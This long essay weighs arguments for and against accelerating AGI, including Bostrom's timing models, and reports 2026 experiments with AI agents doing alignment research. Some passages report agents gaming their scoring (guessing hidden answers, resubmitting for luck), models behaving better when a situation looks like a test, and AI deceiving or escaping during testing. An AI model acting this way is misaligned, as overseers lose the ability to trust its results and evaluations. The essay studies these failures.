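Christiano did not think his reasoning justified acceleration in 2023. In his comment on Conjecture's post, he said faster progress had probably stopped being good on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

He imagined that somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by about 2018. Progress after that would have been slower, because researchers would already have found the easy improvements and companies would already have been paying for larger training runs. The world would have had longer to respond to the danger, and researchers would have done more good safety work. By 2023, he thought faster progress was probably harmful, but less harmful than it would seem to people who ignored the slower progress that followed.

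He thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind about this, because safety research done in 2023 might turn out to matter so little compared with research done near the end that faster progress was worthwhile. But if catastrophically dangerous AI was very close, faster progress could do a lot of harm. Conjecture's writers agreed that there had been a turning point but put it at about GPT-2, one model earlier. They also thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had led the field to build ever larger general-purpose language models, and that some of the other approaches it might have taken would have been safer. If so, an early GPT-3 would have given researchers extra time but also steered the field toward a less safe kind of AI.

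The formula helps explain why there should be a turning point. The value of k is how much the years gained are worth relative to the years lost. In 2010, researchers had no language models worth studying, so losing years then would have mattered little for safety. As models improve, those years become more valuable, and k falls towards one. Once the endgame has begun, the years lost to acceleration are endgame years too, so there are no less valuable years left to give up. There is also less time left in which a slowdown in progress could make up for the lost time.

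So a person can think both that it was good for deep learning to start early and that companies should now slow down. Both opinions follow from wanting as much time as possible with systems worth studying. Altman allowed for the same change of direction in his essay when he called for slowing down at critical moments, though he did not say how developers would recognise one.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that OpenAI has since stopped expecting AGI to arrive in a single breakthrough and now sees its development as a continuous process of small improvements. If takeoff will be gradual whatever companies do, they have less reason to hurry to make it gradual.

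### Choosing under uncertainty about takeoff

The first objection to Hadshar and Lintz was that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter who raised this agreed that OpenAI had some influence, but thought it was mainly the ability to make AGI come sooner. One reply accepted that companies have more direct control over when AGI arrives than over how fast takeoff is.

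AGI could come early and takeoff could be slow without one causing the other. Suppose developers need only a great deal of computing power and many small improvements. Then AGI might come fairly soon, and takeoff might be gradual because no single discovery makes a large difference. The short timeline and slow takeoff that Altman hoped for would occur together, but a company that had brought AGI forward by two years would not have made takeoff any slower. Hadshar and Lintz mostly argue that slow takeoff is more likely given short timelines, whereas a company deciding whether to hurry needs to know what effect hurrying would have.

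Another commenter answered that a company has to act without knowing what kind of world it is in, and should weigh the possibilities. They described two worlds and guessed at humanity's chance of survival in each.

| | With acceleration | Without acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard | 0% | 1% |
| Overhang matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |

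If the two worlds are equally likely, acceleration gives an average chance of survival of 25 per cent, against 3 per cent without it. Acceleration remains the better choice unless the probability of the second world is below about 2 per cent, because people in the first world are almost certain to die anyway and a company that speeds up there can reduce their chance of survival only slightly.

The method is sound, and it answers the complaint that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because a company can reasonably bet on something it does not control. But the result depends almost entirely on the guessed probabilities. If acceleration instead lowered the chance of survival from 20 to 10 per cent in the hard world and raised it from 50 to 55 per cent in the other, and the two worlds were equally likely, the average chance of survival would be 32.5 per cent with acceleration and 35 per cent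 without it. The commenter's version favours speed because it assumes that careful preparation is nearly worthless in the hard world and that an early start makes survival ten times as likely in the other.

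## The argument that waiting has costs of its own

Bostrom rejects the shift argument's assumption that waiting does no harm. About 170,000 people die every day. He thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing, so many people who die during a delay might otherwise have lived for centuries. If so, it could be right to bring AGI forward even if doing so made it somewhat less safe.

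### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom argues from a person-affecting standpoint, meaning that he considers only people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill her at once, but without it she can expect to live only a few more months. She could wait for a better surgeon but might die first. From this standpoint, he thinks it is wrong to compare building AGI to playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to build it will die anyway.

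His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. So this startling figure comes mainly from the assumption about how long people would live. Bostrom later stressed that he was not calling a 97 per cent risk acceptable, only showing that life expectancy rises up to that point.

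### When waiting stops being worthwhile

If safety research lowers the risk, people also have to choose when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the launch risk. In Bostrom's basic model, life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", Nick Bostrom models when people should launch AGI to maximise their own life expectancy. He sets their annual risk of death at one in 40 before AGI and one in 1,400 after a successful launch, but the launch itself could kill everyone. If safety research cuts that launch risk by 10 per cent of its current level each year, people should launch when it reaches about 19 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, they should wait eight months.

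Suppose another year of research would reduce the risk of dying from the launch of AGI from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. One person in 40 would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving an immediate launch. Those deaths would lower the overall chance of survival by about two percentage points. This offsets the gain from the research, so the year is hardly worth waiting for.

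With a starting risk of 50 per cent and the same rate of progress, the best wait is more than nine years. But if research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting gains too little. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because the risk soon becomes small. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful.

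Bostrom's death rate of one in 40 a year is too high for the next few years. It gives the right average lifespan, but it assumes that people are equally likely to die in every year, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With that rate in the same formula, the risk at which to launch falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, and the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The wait would be a little shorter in practice, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

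His fuller models depend less on the death rate. In them, he discounts the future by 3 per cent a year and assumes that life after AGI is twice as good as life now and that people are mildly averse to gambling with their lifespans. Delay then does harm even if nobody dies, because people have to wait for the better life.

### The safety windfall

The basic model treats every year of safety research alike. In a later version, Bostrom assumes that research progresses at different rates before AGI and during the pause before deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, because researchers will then have the real system. They can run it in a confined environment, look for ways it fails, change it, and use it to help with their work. He expects them to solve the easiest problems first, so he divides the pause into four subphases with slower and slower progress. The rates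 in one of his eight scenarios are as follows.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 10 years | 5% | Study theories and weaker systems |
| Pause, first subphase | 0.3 years | 70% | Test and reshape the real system |
| Pause, second subphase | 1 year | 25% | Continue with the help of advanced AI |
| Pause, third subphase | 5 years | 5% | Work on the harder problems that remain |
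| Pause, fourth subphase | No limit | 2% | Do fundamental research |

The other scenarios put AGI zero, five or 20 years away or vary the slower rates, but all eight have the same 70 and 25 per cent windfall. Bostrom chose these numbers to illustrate his reasoning and did not estimate them from data. He also assumes the windfall is the same size no matter how much preparation comes before it. This assumption favours speed, because researchers who had spent ten years developing tests might learn more from their first months with AGI than researchers who had spent none.

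Bostrom first takes the date of AGI as given and asks how long people should pause. He then lets them choose that date too, including having AGI immediately. The table shows both results for the scenario above, with the launch risks calculated from his formula.

| Risk if launched now | Best pause if AGI takes 10 years | Launch risk | Best launch date if people can hurry AGI | Launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
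| 5% | 1.2 months | 2.7% | 0.3 years from now | 3.5% |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 8.3% | 1.3 years from now | 10.5% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 15.6% | 1.3 years from now | 26.1% |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 25.0% | 7.2 years from now | 30.9% |

With a starting risk of 20 per cent, it is best to have AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years to gain the full safety windfall, and then launch. The launch then comes nine years earlier than if AGI arrived on its default date. Even with a starting risk of 80 per cent, it comes about four years earlier. This pattern is behind Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then take time before launching it.

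The closer AGI is, the more his advice is about slowing down. Once AGI is available, there is nothing left to accelerate, and he uses his model only to calculate how long to pause. In his first scenario, the pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20 per cent and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent.

The pause also gives people time to find out how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, nobody knows the true risk at first, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to three years and reduces the average launch risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

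### What an early start does to the risk

In every row of the table above, hurrying makes the launch more dangerous. The reason is in Bostrom's formula for launch risk:

launch risk = starting risk × exp(−(r₁ × years before AGI + reduction during the pause))

Here r₁ is the rate of safety progress before AGI. Each year before AGI reduces the final risk by the same proportion, however much researchers achieve later. For a pause of any given length, an earlier arrival therefore means a higher final risk.

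Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year before AGI and by 40 per cent a year during the pause.

| Years before AGI | Years of pause | Launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 2 | 4.3% |

In Bostrom's model, losing five years before AGI raises the risk from 7.2 to 9.3 per cent. Extending the pause by six months would roughly offset that increase, and extending it from one year to two would more than offset it. But people who can pause for two years after an early arrival can usually do the same after a late one, which would bring the risk down to 4.3 per cent. Nothing in the model makes a longer pause easier to arrange when AGI comes early, so Bostrom and Byrnes agree on safety alone.

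Bostrom recommends speed because people die during a delay and the benefits of AGI come later. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, launching nine years sooner adds about two percentage points to the launch risk. At the death rate he assumes, about a fifth of the people now alive would die in those nine years. At the present world death rate, about 7 per cent would die, which is still much more than the two-point increase in risk.

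The case for hurrying is weaker if AGI is more dangerous. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, hurrying raises the launch risk from about 16 to 26 per cent. At Bostrom's death rate, someone alive today has a 72 per cent chance of living to the early launch and surviving it, against 64 per cent for the later one. At the present world death rate, the chances are about 73 per cent for the early launch and 77 per cent for the later one. At that rate, the case for hurrying depends on the value of having the benefits sooner, because fewer of the people now alive would survive to enjoy them.

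### Dangers to humanity as a whole

Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival can have reason not to wait. During a delay, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy civilisation when a superintelligence might have prevented it. Damon Binder published a simple model of this trade-off in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the yearly chance of such a disaster. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same condition to value an extra month of safety research.

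"Safety" here means the chance that the launch succeeds. If another year would raise that chance from 80 to 82 per cent, safety improves by 2.5 per cent of its current level. People should wait if the background hazard is lower than this. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the launch risk is 20 per cent, and research cuts that risk by 10 per cent a year. Under Binder's rule, people should wait about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1 per cent. Bostrom's basic model gives eight months for the same launch risk and rate of progress. The results differ mainly because Bostrom counts every ordinary death as a harm of waiting, whereas Binder's rule counts only the disasters that would end humanity's future.

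Economists have also argued that faster growth could increase people's long-run chance of survival, even if it raises the danger at first. In Bostrom's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity is in a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy them but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As they become richer, further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety.

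Aschenbrenner later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives their formula for the yearly risk of extinction:

risk = constant × C^ε × x^β

Economic growth raises consumption and makes the world more dangerous. But if people give up a larger share of output to reduce the risk as they become richer, and that share rises fast enough, the risk eventually falls again. Economists call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve. Suppose the risk is 0.5 per cent a year until people get past the peak. If that takes 60 years, the total risk is about 26 per cent, but if the economy grows twice as fast and it takes 30, the total is about 14 per cent.

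Speed helps in this example because the risk builds up with time, but other risks come with progress itself, a distinction Gan credits to Trammell and Aschenbrenner. If inventing a technology carries a fixed danger, people face the same danger whether they invent it this year or in ten years. Launching AGI is mainly a risk of this second kind, except that the danger falls as safety research advances. The argument therefore supports hurrying to AGI only if AGI would end enough other dangers to make up for the safety research lost. It also assumes that people spend more on safety as the danger grows, and *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a lack of coordination could prevent this.

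### Counting people who do not exist yet

For someone who counts future generations equally, a long delay does little harm compared with the good it could do. Billions of people may die during the delay, but if it improves humanity's chances even slightly, many more may live later. Bostrom did much to make this view influential. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) showed that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of losing humanity's future. In 2013, he estimated that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

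In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom recalls that estimate and is dismayed that Bostrom now leaves future generations for later work. He thinks this lets Bostrom argue for speed and then, if anyone objects, say he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom did tell readers of his paper that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that he thinks it deserves a voice in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each plausible ethical view has some influence. He replied to one critic that the view in his earlier papers was even further from how governments make decisions, since governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

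One reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic model to test how much the result depends on leaving out future people. The reader supposed that people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. This lowers their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the launch risk from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. If they would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tried.

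The model's case for haste is seriously weakened by how little life expectancy changes as the launch date moves away from the one that maximizes it. Even a modest concern for future people can therefore delay the recommended launch by a decade. But it doesn't follow that the launch should be delayed indefinitely. Bostrom worries that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban, which would lose much of the future that the pause was meant to protect.

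### Longer lives for survivors and death for everyone else

The sharpest dispute began with a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The reader who had rebuilt his model pointed out that the model then treats two different choices as equal. In one, everyone has a 97 per cent chance of dying and a 3 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years. In the other, somebody kills 97 per cent of people so that the remaining 3 per cent can live that long. Almost everyone would find the second choice horrifying, but the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it will probably leave nobody to have descendants.

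Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out fairness and the possibility that extra years are worth less the longer people live, which his later models partly take into account. He also thought there might be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. A random lottery would give everyone the same chance, but it would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes.

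The reader answered that the later models still accept large risks at the best launch date. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and progress is 5 per cent a year, the launch comes when the risk is still 32 per cent. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting them die is also less convincing when a company decides to launch a system it knows may kill everyone. But he is right on the narrower point that a calculation of life expectancy can inform a decision without settling what people are permitted to do to each other.

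### What people now alive want

Even people who exist today may not want what the model maximises. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that they also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that they have these wishes, but he thinks concern for parents and grandparents, who have less time left, may roughly offset concern for children and grandchildren, which favours waiting. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis.

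Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. If policymakers give extra weight to those who are worse off, as some ethical theories recommend, they should favour a somewhat earlier date.

Haggstrom thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The available polling suggests such agreement would be hard to get soon. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

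One defender of Bostrom's approach replied that people show little concern for the distant future in practice, since they have fewer children than ever and keep burning fossil fuels. The defender also cited a survey in which people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. This is some evidence that most people are not mainly concerned with future generations, but it doesn't show that they would accept a 10 or 20 per cent risk that they and everyone they know will die within a few years.

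### Other costs and other cures

In Bostrom's model, most of the danger comes at launch, so people can hurry to AGI and study it for a year or more without the system causing a catastrophe in the meantime. Gan instead uses a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* between the danger of building a stronger system and the danger of having a system of a given strength in the world. A pause stops only the first. If AGI can escape or do harm while researchers are still testing it, hurrying to AGI means spending the pause with a very dangerous system and less preparation. Gan concedes that later research may be more productive, but it cannot protect people from dangers that come before it.

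Gan's main scenario is based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering. A company that then develops AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance falls to 8 per cent if the company first uses all its computing power for safety research and then develops AI on the same schedule, only later. This holds even at the lowest research productivity at which the plan keeps the monthly risk and the total delay within Gan's limits. These figures also depend on judgment, but they show that doing safety research first can be the better choice in a model that includes dangers before launch.

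Bostrom accepts that the world could become more dangerous during a pause, for instance because AI makes it easier to produce bioweapons. With AGI available now and a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best length for a pause falls from 1.3 years to under seven months if the death rate doubles during it. He treats this danger as a reason not to pause for long, but it is also a reason not to reach that stage sooner than necessary, especially if people could use the time before it to prepare.

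Better medicine would make people more willing to wait for AGI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years, even without AGI. They might then be willing to delay AGI for 50 years, because they would be less likely to die in that time than they are to die within ten years today. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though the reader considered it the obvious alternative to hurrying AGI. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people's bodies for later revival, would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting, but noted that medical progress had been slow and that few people had chosen to be frozen.

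### Choosing one date without the other

Bostrom draws no policy from his models, partly because nobody can simply set the date of superintelligence. People may be unable to reach the best date, or may do more harm by trying. He applies this warning in detail to pauses but not to acceleration, which could also go wrong. Where hurrying is the best choice in his model, he assumes that one decision-maker controls both the arrival of AGI and the pause that follows.

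A company that trains a larger model today may bring AGI forward without being able to guarantee a pause before launch. In the scenario with AGI ten years away and a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best plan is to have AGI now and launch it after 1.3 years, at a risk of 10.5 per cent. If competition forces the company to launch immediately, the risk is 20 per cent. If AGI had arrived on its default date and the company had launched it without a pause, the risk would have been 12 per cent.

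## How much more useful safety research is when AGI is near

Bostrom's safety windfall and Christiano's factor of ten are both guesses at how much more safety researchers achieve in a year with near-AGI systems than in a year without them. The smaller this ratio, k, the more extra endgame time people need in return for each year they give up. Nobody has measured k. But one of the main reasons to think it is high is that AI will do much of the research when AGI is near, and in 2026 several teams tested how well AI agents work on alignment problems.

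### What researchers gain by waiting

People see distant dangers poorly, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord called nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learns that AI was not the most serious danger, that another part of AI mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, which would put k above ten.

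However, the experts whose forecasts he cited expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, so his discount applied to a danger 25 to 35 years away. Researchers who expect AGI in two or three years, and who already study the kind of model that may become AGI, are much less likely to be working on the wrong problem.

As an example of how nearsightedness has hurt research, Christiano points to early alignment work, much of which he thinks dealt with problems that RLHF also solves and missed the important ways in which RLHF fails. He thinks researchers can make reasonable predictions about those failures, but learn more by building and studying the system.

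Some failures may not matter, or even appear, until systems are more capable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that a fault can be too minor in weak models for anyone to write a test for it, yet become dangerous in a stronger successor. Other faults may appear only when an agent works on something for days. Researchers can do little about such faults until they have a system that shows them, so k could be far above ten for this kind of work.

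Having the actual system to study helps safety researchers less if it behaves differently in tests than in normal use. A model may behave better than usual when its situation looks like a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Researchers who see a failure may still not know how to fix it. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, Byrnes imagines a researcher with an early AGI that reliably deceives people. She may have no idea how to stop it, or she may find a remedy that only makes the system better at not getting caught. Or she may realise that the whole design is wrong when there is no time left to start again.

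### What researchers lose by waiting

Byrnes's main reason for starting early is that some work needs calendar time, such as persuading a whole field. Evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win general acceptance, partly because younger scientists had to replace opponents who never changed their minds. In a related discussion, someone objected that AI researchers had come to agree about the problem of biased algorithms in about five years. The reply was that agreeing about a problem is easier than establishing safety practices. Bridge builders have practices that everyone accepts and the law requires, but nothing similar existed for biased algorithms after five years.

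Byrnes's point about choosing which kind of AGI to build also favours early work. If somebody proved five years before AGI that no current method could be safe, developers could still look for another approach, but in the last months any other approach would be too far behind to catch up. Byrnes also expects AGI to be harder to delay when it is near than now, because many powerful groups will see that they could build it quickly. For work that changes what people build or whether they wait, an early year can be worth more than a late one, which would put k below one.

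Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simple model in 2022 to show why calendar time matters. In the model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, there is time for all of this work. If acceleration brings AGI two years closer, nobody can finish the 25-year pieces, and getting all 900 person-years of the other work done in exchange would not make up for them.

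Soares expects finding the right concepts to be the slow part of alignment research. General relativity came from Einstein rethinking the problem for years, not from putting more physicists on it. Soares also thinks technical fields often build on slightly mistaken ideas until younger researchers learn enough from those ideas to see what is wrong with them and find better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years of work just before AGI will not be enough, however many talented people join. He thinks the work of observing how an AI behaves is much easier to divide among many people.

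One reader objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide their work more easily, as the rapid progress of technology in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle. Another reader pointed out that researchers may need the results of many experiments to decide which theory to spend years developing. If so, earlier access to better models could keep some of them from choosing the wrong one.

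Soares has also argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time. Talented newcomers tend to start their own programmes instead of joining existing ones. Somebody replied with a simulation in which a few ideas are far better than the rest. The value of the best idea grows almost in proportion to the number of people trying, so more researchers help even if they never work together, but each idea still needs a minimum time to pay off.

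The length of that minimum matters a great deal, and there is little evidence about it. Ord also lists work that has to be done in stages as a reason to start early, but he is less certain of it than of his other reasons, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. Soares chose 25 years as an illustration. If the longest chain of steps in alignment research takes two or three years, people can safely leave much more of the research until late than Soares's model implies.

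AI could shorten the chain by completing each step faster than people do. Simply running more copies would help less. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the "parallelization technology" (such as teams of AI agents) needed to divide up that effort and combine the results. But even very fast AIs would have to wait for long training runs to finish and for people to accept unfamiliar ideas.

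### Whether research could run out without better models

The most extreme case for late work is that early work eventually becomes impossible. The commenter who imagined machine learning frozen at its 2007 level for fifty years thought alignment researchers need capability advances to learn what AGI is likely to look like and to test their methods. If they had learned all they could from existing systems, another year with those systems would be worth nothing, and k would have no upper limit.

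This has happened to individual projects. In mid-2017, Christiano and a colleague tried applying human feedback to a language model, but language models then predated the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the results did not look promising enough to pursue. A team at OpenAI completed its first project of this kind in 2019. Christiano still had useful work to do in the meantime. His first project on human feedback, which did not use language models, had already succeeded, and the later team also had to build the software for larger experiments.

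There is no sign that the field as a whole has ever run out of work in this way. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. They did most of their experiments on small models that anyone can download. Stronger models would open up further directions, since some methods that failed on the small models might work on more capable ones. But researchers who already have more ideas than they can try do not need AGI to come sooner to have enough work.

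### AI agents as alignment researchers

Wen and colleagues wanted to relieve this shortage by having AI do some of the research. They chose a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher looks for a training method that lets the student outperform its teacher. A score of 0 means the student does no better than the teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

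Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

The methods were less effective outside the setting in which the agents had developed them, which used data about which chatbot answers people prefer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on computer code, and the second best made performance on code worse. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspected that its simple version of the method was partly to blame, but also concluded that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of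 the models and data they are given.

The agents also cheated. One ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, because that answer was usually correct. Agents working on code ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, though they caught and disqualified the results.

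In August, Chen and colleagues published a broader experiment on ten faults, including deception, leaks of private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and scored it on several safety tests. Each method's main score was the share it closed of the gap between the original model and a perfect result. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's other abilities did not count.

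The agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. Their methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs and chose the best of roughly 150 attempts, which gave them more chances to be lucky. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average person or the best one. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average for six researchers. The agents' best method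 performed 20 per cent better than the best human one.

The researchers therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine. It is still good evidence that agents can do this cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

The team also ran a test closer to what developers may need when AGI is near and each generation of AI might help align the next. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. These scores cover only the ten faults, and nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

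A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

Both experiments suggest that, for research with a clear score, a year with capable AI is worth much more than a year without it. But researchers already have these agents, so bringing the endgame forward now means giving up years in which AI would be helping. This makes k lower than a comparison between agents and people would suggest, unless the agents of the endgame turn out to be much better than today's.

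### How early work makes late work more valuable

Chen and colleagues' agents relied heavily on earlier human research. People had written and checked the tests that the agents used to measure their progress. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on an approach published in 2023, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent used an established family of training methods. Without an initial review of published research, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 29.4 per cent with it. The team compared only single runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

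If early research makes endgame research more productive, then k depends on how much preparation people do. Suppose the interval lasts six years and the endgame two, and acceleration would shorten the interval to four years and lengthen the endgame to 2.3 years. The table compares a case where an endgame year is always worth ten ordinary years with one where it is worth ten plus one more for each year of preparation.

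| | Interval | Endgame | Total if preparation has no effect | Total if preparation helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 6 years | 2 years | 26 | 38 |
| Acceleration | 4 years | 2.3 years | 27 | 36.2 |

Acceleration looks slightly better if preparation has no effect on the endgame, but worse if it does. In the second case, an endgame year is worth more, but giving up preparation is also a greater loss.

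People may also be better than AI at some of the work that agents depend on. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how agents create such tests and found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Wen and colleagues' agents also did much better when people gave each of them a different, vague starting point, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas. But human guidance does not always help. Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started with an experienced researcher's specific idea.

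Ord describes other ways early work can make later work more valuable. People can find out that they are heading in the wrong direction while there is still time to change course. They can acquire skills that they will use for years, or recruit others who will recruit more people. He thinks an hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work, and that efforts to grow the field or improve its direction could be worth ten times as much if made early. Even research on specific risks can be worth doing early if it shows which risks are real or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

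But recruitment takes time to have much effect. A field that grows by 20 per cent a year takes nearly 13 years to become ten times as large, and in three years it grows by only about 70 per cent. If AGI is close, Ord's strongest reason for early recruitment is therefore much weaker, as is his main reason for putting off specific research.

### Research that is hard to check

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people judge it. In some research, such as the two experiments with Claude, they only need to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they can look at experiments, predictions and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to judge whether an argument is right, and they have a much poorer record of agreeing.

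Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that people can test by experiment. He thinks AIs could then run a huge number of experiments to find better ways of judging conceptual alignment research, for example by studying when a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't. He suggests aiming first for AIs that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, since anyone able to build one could also build the safer, more limited system.

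He also says a short endgame might not be enough because alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research for AIs to learn from and few experts who can correct them. Preparation could help by producing more examples and training more experts.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about conceptual work. They argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if they were not trying to deceive anyone. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies to a powerful AI, because releasing that AI to find out whether it is aligned would be unsafe.

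Scientists make mistakes of judgment too. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They could keep running experiments until they discovered the error, but a developer who wrongly decides that a powerful AI is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

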